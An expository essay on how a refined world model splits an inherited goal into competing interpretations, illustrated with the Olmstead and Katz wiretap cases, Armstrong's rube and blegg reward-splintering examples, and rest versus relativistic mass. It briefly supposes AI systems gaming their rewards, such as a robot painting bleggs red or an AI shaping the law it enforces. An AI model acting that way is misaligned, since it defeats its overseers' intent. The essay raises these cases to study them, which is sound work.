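# Why refining a world model shrinks the region where interpretations of an inherited goal agree

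## How a goal comes to have several interpretations

People and machines hold goals in terms of some picture of the world. When that picture gains a new distinction, there is often more than one way to interpret the old goal. These interpretations agree about the situations in which somebody first framed the goal but may disagree about others. American courts faced a well-documented case of this with the telephone.

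The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, ratified in 1791, protects people and their houses against unreasonable searches. At that time an officer who wanted to learn what went on inside a house mostly had to go in. Trespass and loss of privacy came as a package, and nobody had to decide which of the two the Amendment was about. (An officer could listen under an open window, but that was a small hole.)

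Then people began to hold private conversations by telephone. During Prohibition, federal agents tapped the phones of Roy Olmstead's liquor business without a warrant and without trespassing. In *Olmstead et al. v. United States* (1928), Chief Justice Taft's majority on the U.S. Supreme Court found that this was not a search, because the agents had not entered the defendants' homes or offices and the telephone wires were no more part of a house than the highways were. Justice Brandeis argued in dissent that the framers had regulated trespass because it was how people invaded privacy in their day, so a court that wanted to protect in 1928 what the framers had protected in 1791 had to cover wiretaps too.

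His reading won almost forty years later, when the U.S. Supreme Court (1967) dropped the trespass doctrine in *Katz v. United States*. Agents had fixed a listening device to the outside of a telephone booth to record Charles Katz, whom they suspected of passing on gambling information. The Court reasoned that the Amendment protects people and not simply "areas", so it could not matter that the device never went through the wall of the booth.

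In *Code v2*, the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig (2006) uses the term *latent ambiguity* for cases where a rule is clear in its original context, but two answers fit it equally well once the context changes. His main example is an imaginary FBI worm that copies itself onto every hard disk in the country and looks for one stolen document. It reports back only if it finds the document, and otherwise erases itself. The framers certainly banned general searches without suspicion. But every general search they knew of also involved breaking down doors and emptying drawers, so the ban could have been meant to prevent searches without suspicion or to protect innocent people from the burden of being searched. Lessig finds the same ambiguity in a defendant's right to confront the witnesses against him. In 1791, a defendant and a witness who were face to face could necessarily see each other. Technology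 now allows one to see the other without being seen, and in 1990 the Supreme Court held that one-way confrontation can be enough. Lessig likes that result but cannot trace it to any choice the framers made.

Lessig does not put wiretapping in this class, so the term fits *Olmstead* only by extension. He considers the wiretap an easy case because the framers plainly chose to protect privacy and Brandeis merely translated their choice. Two readings can match all the old cases while other evidence still favours one of them. For wiretapping, that evidence is the history of why anyone wanted the rule. Lessig thinks there is no such evidence for the worm. Yet even in the wiretapping case, which he considers easy, he thinks a majority of the Court reached the wrong answer in 1928.

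### The terms

A *world model* is the set of states an agent can tell apart, together with its expectations about them. Writers on artificial agents also call this an *ontology*. A *refinement* keeps every old state but divides some of them or adds states that the old model did not cover.

Let $S$ be the set of old states and $T$ the set of new ones. If the old model covered a new state $t$, then $q(t)$ is the old state that $t$ came from. The map $q$ drops the added distinction, so it sends both "general search that the householder notices" and "general search that nobody notices" to "general search". It is undefined for new states that the old model didn't cover.

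An *inherited goal* is a goal that its holder first stated over $S$, say as a score $U(s)$, and then carried into the newer model. The *familiar states* are the situations in which the holder first learned or stated it. An *interpretation* is a score $V$ over the new states that matches the old goal on the familiar ones, within some tolerance $\varepsilon$:

$$|V(t) - U(q(t))| \le \varepsilon/2 \quad \text{for every familiar } t.$$

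The *agreement region* of a collection of interpretations is the set of new states on which no two of them differ by more than $\varepsilon$. For yes-or-no goals, take $\varepsilon = 0$. One can also define the region over choices between states, as the set of choices where all the interpretations rank the same option higher. Familiar states always fall inside the agreement region, because two scores within $\varepsilon/2$ of the same number are within $\varepsilon$ of each other. A concept has *split* when a refinement leaves it with interpretations that disagree somewhere. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher who has formalized the idea, calls this splintering.

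The size of the agreement region depends on which interpretations go into the collection. If every function that fits the familiar states counts, the region contains only those states, because a function can take any value elsewhere. For example, a rule that protects privacy except on telephones with an odd serial number fits the searches of 1791 perfectly. So one normally admits only *natural interpretations*, which are simple to state in the new model and contain no arbitrary exceptions. This definition depends heavily on what counts as simple, and people can disagree about that.

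In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc (2011) describes an agent whose utility function is defined on the states of an ontology it no longer believes in. His example is an agent taught classical physics whose task is to keep a region of space at a given temperature, which it understands through the movement of atoms. If it adopts a quantum ontology that may contain no reference to atoms, it cannot evaluate any plan until it has translated its goal.

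De Blanc's remedy is to map the new states back to the old ones and give each new state the score of its image. Unlike $q$, his map returns probabilities. He tried it on an agent that wants to stand at the right end of a corridor with four positions and then learns that there are five. The best map he found, over ten runs of a simple search, sent each end to the corresponding old end and the middle position to each of the two old middle positions with probability about one half. The translated goal was still the right end. That is surely the sensible answer, but even here de Blanc notices a second, slightly strained candidate, one step short of the right end, since the corridor is longer than the agent thought.

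### Where interpretations part

Composing the old score with $q$ does not fully settle how to interpret the goal, and the reason differs between the two places where interpretations disagree.

Interpretations can disagree inside an old state that the refinement has divided, as they do about the worm. "General search" was one state in 1791 and is now at least two, and the familiar examples are all burdensome searches. The recipe gives burdensome and non-burdensome searches the same score, which treats the new distinction as irrelevant. That may be right, but it is one interpretation among several, and the familiar cases do not favour it over a rule about burdens. The only way to rule out this kind of disagreement is to insist that every part of a divided state keep the old score, which assumes the answer to the question in dispute.

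They can also disagree on states that the old model never covered, where $q$ has no value and the recipe gives no answer. The wiretap fits most naturally here, since the framers' model had no entry for a conversation between two houses over a wire. But the line between the two kinds of case is not sharp, and lawyers argue about where it runs. Part of the dispute in *Olmstead* was over what $q$ should be. Taft wrote that the agents had used "the sense of hearing and that only", which classed the wiretap as listening from outside, something the law had always left alone.

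Refining a world model and meeting an unfamiliar situation are separate events, and either can happen without the other. A commenter pressed this point on Armstrong, who had linked his account of splitting to the failures of machine-learning systems on inputs unlike their training data. Suppose engineers train a classifier to tell cats from dogs using only black cats and white dogs, so that it learns to go by colour. Then they show it a white cat. It labels the cat a dog, but its model still has the same possible pictures and the same two labels. On this view, refinement is a change that a system makes to its own model, and receiving unfamiliar input does not by itself make that change.

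Armstrong asked in reply why the distinction between unfamiliar input and bad refinements mattered, since a remedy for one might well work for the other. The commenter answered that it matters for prevention. To guard against unfamiliar input, one can improve the surroundings or teach the system to notice that they have changed, while preventing bad refinements requires changing how the system learns. He agreed that the options are much the same once the trouble has arrived. Both points seem right. Unfamiliar input moves the agent out of the agreement region without changing the region, as when the agent meets a white cat, about which "cat" and "black animal" already disagreed. Refinement changes the set of states over which one draws the region.

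### Measuring the agreement region

Saying that the region shrinks requires a measure of its size, and there are at least three reasonable measures.

The most direct measure of the region where interpretations agree is the share of distinguishable states that lie in it. If a model describes a police operation by whether officers enter a home and whether they learn something private, there are four combinations. The trespass reading and the privacy reading agree on two of them (both things happen, or neither does), so the share is one half. But the share depends on which parts of the model are detailed. If each of the two disputed combinations is divided into ten kinds, the share drops from 2 in 4 to 2 in 22, about 9 percent, although there is no new disagreement.

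Weighting states by their probability under familiar conditions avoids that. Lessig illustrates how this works with made-up numbers, though he grants that nobody can really quantify privacy. Suppose that a rule against trespass protected 90 percent of personal privacy in 1791, but only 50 percent after the telephone. The two readings then disagree about a tenth of private life in 1791 and about half of it after the telephone. But the drop appears only if one updates the weights to the 1920s. Someone who keeps using the 1791 weights will always get 90 percent, because telephone calls had probability zero then. This measure is therefore good for explaining why nobody noticed the ambiguity at the time, but poor for predicting later disagreements.

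An agent should usually care about the share of states on which the interpretations agree, counting only the states it could bring about. How many states an agent can bring about is a separate capability from how finely it can distinguish them. A student who reads a physics textbook learns to distinguish more states but gains hardly any power to bring them about. Wiretapping, as used against Olmstead, did add power. Everyone already had the concept of overhearing a conversation without entering the house, but the government could now do it to anybody with a telephone, at length and in secret. An agent can become able to bring about states on which the interpretations disagree without any change in the count or the familiar probability. Whether the region of agreement must shrink is a separate question, and the answer depends partly on which measure is used.

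### Acting only where the interpretations agree

An agent that cannot settle on one interpretation of its goal can still act by choosing the best outcome within reach that lies in the agreement region. It loses almost nothing if nearly all reachable outcomes lie in that region, but gives up most of its options if few do. Every interpretation might rank some of the excluded outcomes above the remaining ones, since interpretations can agree that an outcome is good but disagree about how good it is.

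The rule also assumes that holding back is safe, but often it isn't, because declining to choose between readings can amount to choosing one. In 1928, the Supreme Court had to either uphold or overturn Olmstead's conviction. Lessig (1996), in *Reading the Constitution in Cyberspace*, expects judges who face a contested translation to defer to the elected branches, and he fears that this will mostly favour the government's power to search.

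Armstrong made a softer proposal in *By default, avoid ambiguous distant situations* (2019). His central case is a race of beings bred to be willing slaves, without the coercion and misery that ordinarily go with slavery. If such beings already existed, he thinks, there would be no point in freeing them against their wishes, and it would be unclear whether to change those wishes. He thinks it is much clearer that they should not be created in the first place, and that robots without consciousness would be better. He therefore suggests an automatic penalty on any situation in which the usual connotations of a strong preference no longer go together. The penalty holds "initially at least", and other preferences can outweigh it. Armstrong notes that the old connotations of sexuality already no longer go together, and that people may be perfectly content with that on reflection.

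Armstrong admits that this builds in a bias towards the status quo. One reader tested it by reversing the comparison, asking whether people in a world where everyone was already happy and nobody could conceive of liberty should switch to our values. The reader found no clear answer and took that as some support for the penalty, but still worried about privileging whatever values we happen to have. Armstrong replied that he is trying to work out the values of actual humans, so the ones they hold now do get a special place. That describes his project fairly, but it won't persuade anyone who doubts the project.

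Another commenter gave a better defence of the penalty, arguing that it follows from maximising. An agent that is good at getting what it ranks highest will bring about whichever situation it has overrated most, whereas if it underrates a situation, it merely misses an opportunity. It should therefore give doubtful situations low estimates. Armstrong said he would think about it, and agreed when the commenter asked again four years later. The problem also gets worse as the agent can reach more doubtful situations, because the worst overestimate among them grows. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the largest of a hundred averages about 2.5 standard deviations, and the largest of a million nearly 5.

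## Bleggs and rubes: an example small enough to count

The effect of a refinement on the agreement region is easiest to follow with objects so simple that we can list every possible kind. Armstrong borrowed his example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher. A *rube* is a smooth red cube that contains palladium and does not glow in the dark. A *blegg* is a furred blue egg that contains vanadium and does glow. Every object found so far is one or the other, so a person can sort them correctly by any one property.

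### Features, environments and probabilities

In 2020 Armstrong used these objects to illustrate a general account of what happens when an agent swaps one imperfect model for another. He writes a model as

$$M=\{F,E,Q\}.$$

Here $F$ is a set of features, $E$ is the set of environments in which the model is valid, and $Q$ gives the probability of some facts given others. In the ideal gas model, the features are pressure, volume, temperature and amount of gas, the environments are ordinary temperatures and pressures, and $Q$ is the gas law, which gives any one of the features from the other three. Armstrong deliberately leaves out a perfect model that the others approximate, because no agent has one and he thinks the problem arises when an agent moves from one flawed model to the next.

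A model $M^*$ refines $M$ if it covers at least the same environments and does better by some standard, such as accuracy or simplicity. For example, the van der Waals equation refines the ideal gas law by accounting for the size of the molecules. The map $q$ drops the size, so a litre of nitrogen and a litre of oxygen both become a litre of gas. A later primer, *Concept Extrapolation* (2023), describes splitting more loosely, as concepts shifting while the world changes over time. In the 2020 version, the model changes and the world can stay the same.

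Now let $R$ be a reward on the old features. A *refactoring* of $R$ is a reward $R^*$ on the new features with

$$R^*(e)=R(q(e))$$

for every new environment $e$ to which $q$ applies. This is an interpretation with zero tolerance. Suppose that the old goal was to count red objects, in a model that had only colour and texture, and that the new model adds shape and glow. Counting red objects is still a refactoring. So is counting smooth objects, or cubes, or objects that stay dark, and so is any mixture of the four counts whose weights add up to 1. One of Armstrong's mixtures is

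$$R_{\text{cube}}+\tfrac12 R_{\text{smooth}}+\tfrac12 R_{\text{dark}}-R_{\text{red}}.$$

This reward gets colour backwards, yet every rube still scores 1 and every blegg scores 0. Armstrong points out that an agent with this reward could even score objects correctly when it could see only their colour. If it saw red, it would infer that the object was also a smooth, dark cube and give it a 1.

The example works only if $q$ applies just to pure rubes and bleggs, leaving mixed objects with no counterpart in the old model. If $q$ instead dropped shape and glow from every object, it would map a smooth red egg to "smooth and red", which scored 1 under the old goal. Counting cubes gives the egg 0, so it would not be a refactoring of that goal. Leaving mixed objects out seems right, since extending $q$ to them would settle in advance which features matter.

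### Counting the possible kinds

Each object has $k$ two-valued features, which always go together in familiar objects, and each interpretation follows a different feature. All $k$ interpretations agree about an object only if its features all belong to the same type. Of the $2^k$ possible kinds of object, only the pure rube and the pure blegg meet this condition. The agreement region therefore covers every kind when colour is the only feature, 50 percent of kinds with colour and texture, 12.5 percent with four features, and 6.25 percent when the metal inside is added as a fifth.

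One of Armstrong's slides shows one of the other thirty kinds, a red furred egg that contains vanadium and doesn't glow, next to a question mark. Majority voting among the features, which is one more interpretation that fits the familiar objects, makes it a blegg by three to two. Adding this interpretation or Armstrong's mixtures doesn't change the region where all the interpretations agree, because the single-feature rules already disagree about everything except the pure types. It can change how far apart the interpretations are. For example, a red egg that is otherwise like a blegg scores 1 by colour and −1 by the mixture above.

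Each added feature halves the share because it adds a new interpretation. A feature does this only if it used to go along with the type. Suppose instead that familiar rubes and bleggs both come in two sizes. No rule based on size can tell them apart, so size adds no interpretation. The new model has twice as many kinds of object and the interpretations agree on twice as many, so the share stays the same.

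### Counting by probability

With five features, the interpretations disagree about 94 percent of the possible kinds, although nobody has yet come across any of them. To see what happens when mixed objects start to turn up, suppose that each feature independently departs from the object's type with probability $p$. The interpretations still agree if no feature departs. They also agree if every feature does, because a rube with everything wrong is indistinguishable from a blegg. The weight of the agreement region is therefore

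$$(1-p)^k+p^k.$$

If $p$ is 1 percent, this comes to about 95 percent for five features, 61 percent for fifty and 37 percent for a hundred. It falls to half at 69. So an agent can learn to see dozens of new features before the interpretations disagree about most of the objects it meets, even though they agree on only a tiny share of the possible kinds long before then.

These numbers depend heavily on the independence assumption, under which each new feature removes 1 percent of the remaining agreement. If instead no object has more than one wrong feature, each new feature removes a further 1 percent of all objects, and the agreed weight falls to zero at a hundred features. A third possibility is that every mixed object comes from a faulty batch, which makes up 2 percent of all objects and in which each feature comes out at random. Each feature is still wrong 1 percent of the time, but the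 agreed weight never drops below 98 percent, however many features the agent learns to see.

| Features | Share of possible kinds | Independent departures | At most one departure per object | Departures only in a faulty batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 98% | 98% | 99% |
| 5 | 6.25% | 95% | 95% | 98% |
| 50 | about 2 in $10^{15}$ | 61% | 50% | 98% |
| 100 | about 2 in $10^{30}$ | 37% | 0% | 98% |

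With five features, the choice of assumption hardly affects the answer, but with a hundred, the answer could be almost anything depending on the assumption. Features that share a cause tend to go wrong together, so assuming independence is probably too pessimistic for many real concepts.

The features may also differ in reliability. In one of Armstrong's variations, an AI learns about the metal inside only after its training. It then finds that every rube in training held palladium, but many rubes outside training hold vanadium. If the metal is wrong in 20 percent of objects and the other four features are each wrong in 1 percent, the agreed weight is about 77 percent. If every feature were wrong in only 1 percent of objects, it would take 26 features to lower the agreed weight that far.

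A more serious problem is that an agent can change $p$. In *Reward splintering for AI design*, Armstrong separates correlations that fail because an AI has learned more about the world from correlations that its own policy breaks. He imagines an AI whose job is to enforce the law. During training, the law is fixed or changes for reasons unrelated to the AI. If the AI becomes powerful enough to influence the law, its content depends on what the AI does, and Armstrong wants the AI to be especially cautious in that case. The same thing can happen with rubes. A robot rewarded for every red object has a reason to paint bleggs, and the 95 percent figure comes from a world where nobody had a reason to paint them.

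### Refinements that split nothing

Adding features does not always split a goal. If the model gains shape and glow but every actual object is still a pure rube or a pure blegg, Armstrong says the goal does not split, because mixed objects have probability zero. Yet the same step shrinks the region of agreement from 50 percent to 12.5 percent of possible kinds. Armstrong is in effect measuring the region by probability, so his verdict would change if a mixed object, such as a red egg, appeared.

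Finer shades of colour are harmless by either measure. Armstrong replaces red and blue with four colours (red, reddish purple, bluish purple and blue) and supposes that some familiar rubes are reddish purple and some familiar bleggs are bluish purple. The old count of red objects becomes a count of red and reddish-purple ones, which still matches the counts by shape, texture and glow. A stricter rule that accepts only pure red gets the familiar reddish-purple rubes wrong, so it is not a candidate. The interpretations now agree on 4 kinds out of 32 instead of 2 out of 16, which is the same share.

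This does rely on the purple rubes being familiar. If everybody had learned the word "red" from pure red objects and purple ones had turned up later, the strict and the broad reading would both fit, and they would disagree about purple. (Armstrong found that the order of refinements can matter too.)

He also distinguishes between splitting a feature and splitting the reward that depends on it. In *Reward splintering for AI design*, an AI earns a reward whenever somebody clicks to say that they were happy with an interaction. It then learns to recognise smiles, and in its training data people smiled almost exactly when they clicked. The reward could now be for clicks or for smiles, but so far the difference doesn't matter, because whatever produces more of one produces more of the other. The reward itself splits only when the AI meets cases where people smile without clicking or click without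 smiling, such as smiling people who leave before the survey and bored people who click at random.

### Rules with arbitrary exceptions

Under the strict definition of a refactoring, a single odd object can make two interpretations of a goal disagree. Armstrong imagines a billion rubes, a trillion bleggs and one furred rube. The number of red objects then differs from the number of smooth objects by one part in a billion, so adding a small tolerance to the definition is enough to treat the two counts as equal.

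Armstrong's next example is a more serious problem. The extra object is now a perfect rube, including the palladium, and the rule is "count the red objects, except this one". This rule matches the old goal on every training object, so it is as good a refactoring as any other. The object need not be new. Armstrong notes that keeping the training set around for a few more seconds is enough, since a rule can make an exception for later times. Tolerance would cover one exception, but a rule can make any number of them. For example, "count the red objects, except any that leave the factory after today" matches the old goal on every past object.

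This is an old puzzle about induction. The philosopher Nelson Goodman defined *grue* to apply to green things examined before a certain date and to blue things not examined before then. All the emeralds examined before that date fit "green" and "grue" equally well.

With four features there are 14 mixed kinds of object. If rules can make arbitrary exceptions, they can put each kind on either side, so 16,384 rules fit the two pure types. Allowing all of these rules leaves the agreement region unchanged, because the four single-feature rules already disagreed about each of the 14 kinds. The region shrinks when rules can pick out individual objects. It then includes only the pure rubes and bleggs that people have already seen, instead of all of them, including those still to come. With five features, each with an independent 1 percent chance of departing from its type, the chance that all the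 interpretations agree about the next object drops from 95 percent to zero.

Armstrong therefore considers only *natural refactorings*, which correspond to natural interpretations. They need to match the old reward only approximately, but they must be simply stated and use simple new features. The reward splits if at least two natural refactorings differ noticeably. Armstrong admits that this definition is full of weasel words. "Approximately" and "noticeably" only require choosing a tolerance, but he doesn't define "simply", the condition that excludes nearly every rule that fits the data.

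### How much rests on "simply"

The objects in this example have only a colour (red or blue) and a shape (cube or egg). The rules "red" and "cube" agree on two of the four kinds of object, red cubes and blue eggs. The same objects can also be described by their colour and a different feature, *match*, which is present in red cubes and blue eggs and absent in the other two kinds. Colour and match together carry exactly as much information as colour and shape.

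| Object | Colour | Shape | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rube | red | cube | present |
| Blegg | blue | egg | present |
| Red egg | red | egg | absent |
| Blue cube | blue | cube | absent |

Match is present in every familiar object, so it doesn't distinguish rubes from bleggs. "Red" is now the only one-feature rule that fits the familiar objects. The rule "cube" becomes "red if match is present, otherwise blue", which closely resembles grue. If only one-feature rules count as simple, the agreement region has grown from half of the kinds to all of them.

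An agent that describes objects by shape and match will also find a single simple rule, but its rule is "cube". The two agents can distinguish exactly the same objects, and neither notices any ambiguity, yet they disagree about every red egg and every blue cube. The count of 2 in $2^k$ therefore holds only for a particular list of features. With $k$ features and a suitable choice of matches, the region of agreement would again cover every object.

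Armstrong illustrates the problem with a fairly ordinary feature, which helps answer the objection that nobody would choose match as a basic one. He remarks that adding temperature as a new feature is very different from adding the deviation from a standard temperature. The deviation is zero in all familiar conditions, just as match is always present, and treating the deviation as basic makes some extensions of a goal short and others long.

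The same difficulty affects a more hopeful claim of his. He considers two agents that each track two of the four features, with none in common. They will classify all the training objects alike. He says that once both refine their models to include all four features, they will also agree on whether a natural refactoring exists. That is true if they end up with the same list of features, but being able to tell the same objects apart isn't enough.

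Armstrong suggests that "simply" might mean algorithmic simplicity, measured by the length of the shortest program that computes the rule. That length depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes every length by at most a fixed amount, which hardly matters for long programs. But the programs for rules like "red" and "cube" are so short that the fixed amount can easily be larger than the difference between their lengths.

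The right language may be the one people already use. *Human priors, features and models, languages, and Solmonoff induction* starts from the observation that people grow up needing a mental apparatus that copes with what they meet every day. That is a decent reason to prefer the features "colour" and "shape" to "match", but it doesn't help to choose between colour and shape, because either is enough to tell the objects apart in a world of pure rubes and bleggs.

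*Reward splintering for AI design* replaces the yes-or-no test with a weight. A candidate reward $r$ gets the weight

$$f(r)=e^{-d(r,R)-c(r)},$$

where $d$ measures how far $r$ departs from the given reward on the training data and $c$ measures its complexity. This deals well with exceptions for single objects. Picking out one object in a trillion adds enough complexity to cut the weight of a rule to about a trillionth. There are a trillion such rules, but only one of them makes an exception for any given object, so they barely affect the verdict on it. A sweeping exception such as "after today" takes far fewer words, and the formula penalises it much less.

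The formula also makes the choice of features matter less, because an awkward rule keeps some weight. Suppose needing a longer wording divides a rule's weight by eight. The agent that thinks in colours and matches then favours "red" over "cube" by eight to one, and the agent that thinks in shapes and matches favours "cube" over "red" by the same odds. They still disagree, but each can see that the other's rule is a possible interpretation.

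Another gap is that the formula adds errors to complexity without setting their relative weight. Suppose one label in a thousand is wrong. An exception for that object adds about 7 units of complexity. If a mismatch with the labels adds 1 unit, the plain rule has the lower total, but if it adds 10, the rule with the exception does.

From these weights Armstrong builds a measure of how badly a reward has split. Let $m(r)$ be the most that an agent could expect to score if it pursued $r$ alone. The measure is

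$$\sum_r f(r)\,m(r)-m\Big(\sum_r f(r)\,r\Big),$$

the gap between pursuing each candidate separately and pursuing them all at once. Suppose that a robot can fetch one object and that "red" and "smooth" each have weight 1. If the only objects on offer are furred red ones and smooth blue ones, each rule alone could score 1, which makes 2 in total, but no single object scores more than 1 on the combined reward. The gap is 1. Put a smooth red object on offer and the gap closes, although the two rules still disagree about all the others. So this measure registers a disagreement only when it costs the agent something it could otherwise have had.

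Excluding exceptions can also go wrong. One of Armstrong's readers imagined a factory whose manager keeps one rube and one blegg in a display case for visitors. A sorting robot should leave these two alone, but if its model contains only features such as colour and shape, that rule is an arbitrary exception for two particular objects. Adding a feature for being on display makes the exception short and sensible. A robot limited to natural rules would therefore sort the exhibits with everything else unless somebody had given it that feature.

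One remedy is to measure simplicity by the human's model. *Reward splintering as reverse of interpretability* starts with a person's simple model of what an algorithm should do, and asks that any unavoidable departure from it involve as little complexity, distortion or manipulation as possible. This at least settles whose features count. In Armstrong's main example, the human supervisor tracks only colour, while the AI sees colour, shape, texture and glow. In her model, "red" is clearly the simplest rule. But she may have used colour only because it was an easy way to find the palladium, and a colour-only model cannot represent that reason.

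## Mass: one quantity that became several

Physicists faced a problem like the one with rubes and bleggs when special relativity replaced Newton's mechanics, because "mass" could then refer to more than one quantity. Here the disagreement between the interpretations follows an exact formula, so we can calculate where it starts to matter.

In Newton's mechanics, a body has a single mass. Its momentum is that mass times its velocity, and the same mass measures how hard the body is to accelerate and how strongly gravity pulls on it. The mass stays the same however the body moves and whoever measures it, and the mass of a whole is the sum of the masses of its parts.

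No quantity in special relativity does all of this. Physicists therefore have two ways of talking about mass, which *The expanding universe* (2017) sets side by side. *Rest mass*, written $m_0$, is the mass that an observer measures when the body is at rest relative to her. *Relativistic mass* is

$$m=\gamma m_0,\qquad \gamma=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-v^2/c^2}},$$

where $v$ is the body's speed relative to the observer and $c$ is the speed of light. Relativistic mass times velocity is the momentum, just as in Newton, but relativistic mass grows with speed. Rest mass doesn't depend on speed, but multiplying it by velocity gives too small a momentum. For a body at rest, $\gamma$ is 1 and the two masses are equal.

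### How far the two masses agree

Relativistic mass exceeds rest mass by the fraction $\gamma-1$. Defining mass as force divided by acceleration adds another candidate, because in relativity that ratio depends on the direction of the force. Pushing a moving body sideways gives $\gamma m_0$, the relativistic mass again, but pushing it along its direction of motion gives $\gamma^3 m_0$, which physicists named *longitudinal mass*. *Learning and teaching Einstein's Theory of Special Relativity* (2020), a review of physics education research, counts this confusing pair among the drawbacks of relativistic mass.

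| Speed relative to the observer | Excess of relativistic mass over rest mass | Excess of longitudinal mass over rest mass |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/s (the Earth in its orbit) | 5 parts in a billion | 15 parts in a billion |
| 0.1c | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| 0.5c | 15% | 54% |
| 0.9c | 129% | about 1,100% |

If the holder of a Newtonian goal tolerates a difference of a fraction $\varepsilon$, rest mass and relativistic mass agree up to the speed

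$$v=c\sqrt{1-\frac{1}{(1+\varepsilon)^2}}\approx c\sqrt{2\varepsilon}.$$

The agreement region extends to about 0.14c at a tolerance of 1 percent and to about 420 km/s at one part in a million. The limit is proportional to the square root of the tolerance, so measuring a hundred times more precisely lowers it only by a factor of ten. Admitting longitudinal mass as an interpretation also shrinks the region. At the 1 percent tolerance, the limit falls from 0.14c to about 0.08c.

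Almost everything Newton knew about lay well inside these limits. One exception is the great comet of 1680, whose orbit he worked out in the *Principia*. It passed so close to the Sun that it must have reached about 530 km/s, a speed at which the two masses differ by more than one part in a million. He had no way to notice the difference, since a comet's mass hardly affects its path. Physicists reached the other end of the table around 1901, when Walter Kaufmann deflected electrons emitted by radium at up to about nine tenths of the speed of light.

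The speed in the formula is relative to an observer, so the agreement region contains pairs of a body and an observer rather than just slow bodies. For an observer moving with one of Kaufmann's electrons, the electron's two masses are equal and the laboratory's two masses differ by 129 percent. A Newtonian who wrote down a mass had no reason to record who was measuring it.

### A sealed vessel of water

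Suppose someone has a goal that uses the old word, "keep the mass in this sealed vessel constant". The vessel contains 1 kg of water, which then absorbs about 335 kJ of heat and warms by 80 K. Nothing has leaked, so a Newtonian would say that the mass has not changed.

In relativity, whether the water's mass changes depends on what one counts. The summed rest mass of the molecules stays the same, apart from a tiny increase due to vibrations inside them. But the rest mass of the water as a whole includes the energy of the molecules' motion and of the forces between them, so it rises by 335 kJ divided by $c^2$, or about $4\times10^{-12}$ kg. Keeping that mass constant would require letting out some 120 trillion molecules, which would reduce the summed rest mass that the other interpretation requires one to keep constant.

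Field's two candidates, rest mass and relativistic mass (discussed below), don't quite capture this disagreement, because the vessel is at rest and the two are equal for it. The disagreement comes from the failure of the old rule that a whole weighs as much as its parts. The instruction now has at least three readings, and for any two of them there is some event where they give different results.

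| What happens | Summed rest mass of the particles | Rest mass of the contents as a whole | Relativistic mass of the contents as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kg of water warms by 80 K | unchanged | rises by $4\times10^{-12}$ kg | rises by $4\times10^{-12}$ kg |
| The vessel flies past at 820 m/s | unchanged | unchanged | rises by $4\times10^{-12}$ kg |
| 1 kg of deuterium and tritium fuses and nothing escapes | falls by almost 4 g | unchanged | unchanged |

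For water these differences have no practical importance. The best instruments for comparing kilograms resolve about $10^{-10}$ kg, which is more than twenty times too coarse to detect them. Raising the mass of the water by 1 percent would take about as much energy as a 200-kiloton bomb releases, and the vessel would fail long before the water held enough energy for the differences to affect how the instruction is carried out.

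For nuclear reactions, a tolerance of one part in a thousand no longer hides the disagreement in the last row, even though the vessel hasn't moved. People often say that mass disappears in these reactions. *Learning and teaching Einstein's Theory of Special Relativity* cites a 1976 warning that this confuses the sum of the components' masses, which may change, with the mass of the whole system, which doesn't.

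### Did Newton's word pick one of them?

The philosopher Hartry Field argued in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973) that there is no fact about which quantity Newtonians meant by "mass". If he is right, we can't settle such an instruction by finding out what they meant. Newton believed that momentum is mass times velocity, which is true only of relativistic mass. He also believed that a body's mass doesn't depend on its motion, which is true only of rest mass. To choose between these quantities, we would need a reason to treat one belief as more central to what he meant. But he had no occasion to rank the beliefs, because he thought a single quantity satisfied both.

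Field concluded that the word *partially denoted* both quantities. Devitt (1998), in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference*, summarises this as the view that Newtonians' "mass" did not determinately refer to either one. A sentence containing the word is true if it is true on both readings, false if it is false on both, and otherwise neither. So "the Sun has more mass than the Earth" is true. "Momentum is mass times velocity" and "mass does not depend on motion" are each neither true nor false, although the claim that one quantity satisfies both is false. This seems a fair verdict on Newton. It avoids the absurd result that he was talking about nothing, which would follow if the word could refer only to something that fitted everything he believed about mass.

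Field's rule for sentences closely resembles the policy of acting only where the interpretations agree. It has the same drawback, since it leaves exactly the disputed cases undecided.

The philosophers of science Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend rejected the choice. Kuhn held that Newton's mass and Einstein's are different quantities, even at low speeds, where both can be measured the same way, because Newton's mass is conserved and Einstein's can be converted into energy. Feyerabend argued that classical mass is a property of the body alone, while relativistic mass depends on the body's relation to an observer. If they are right, the inherited goal has no interpretation in the new model, only replacements that happen to give similar numbers.

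Norton (2017), in *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces*, thinks that whether the two theories refer to the same property depends on how close together the possible referents are. Suppose a bag of coins weighs 51 g and each coin weighs about 5 g. We conclude that the bag holds ten coins, because it can't hold 10.2. Similarly, he argues, both theories assign the Moon the same mass apart from tiny errors, and no other property is close enough to be what either theory refers to. The theories can therefore disagree about whether mass is conserved and still refer to the same property of the Moon.

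That is a good answer to Kuhn, but it doesn't answer Field. Relativity has two quantities, rest mass and relativistic mass, and the difference between them approaches zero as speed falls. At the Earth's orbital speed, the Moon's two masses differ by more than 300 billion tonnes, which is only five parts in a billion. Norton loosely describes the common referent as the property that measures resistance to acceleration, but that description fits relativistic mass when a moving body is pushed sideways and longitudinal mass when it is pushed from behind. It fits rest mass only when the body is at rest.

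Appealing to how people came into contact with mass doesn't help either. On causal theories of reference, a word refers to whatever has the right causal relation to its use, so speakers can be badly wrong about a thing and still talk about it. Devitt mentions people who think Einstein invented the atomic bomb but still refer to Einstein. But Newtonians learned about mass from scales and colliding balls, and everything they weighed had both masses, which differed by too little for them to detect. These familiar cases therefore don't determine which of the two "mass" referred to, just as the familiar cases didn't settle the question for rubes.

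*Structural correspondence, indirect reference, and partial truth* (Schurz, 2011) uses classical and relativistic mass to illustrate a theorem about successive theories. If an old theory and its successor both succeed in some domain, then, under conditions Schurz considers natural, the expressions responsible for the old theory's success correspond within that domain to expressions of the new one. This explains why a Newtonian goal has some usable interpretation at low speeds. The theorem does not show that this interpretation is the only one, or guarantee one outside the shared domain.

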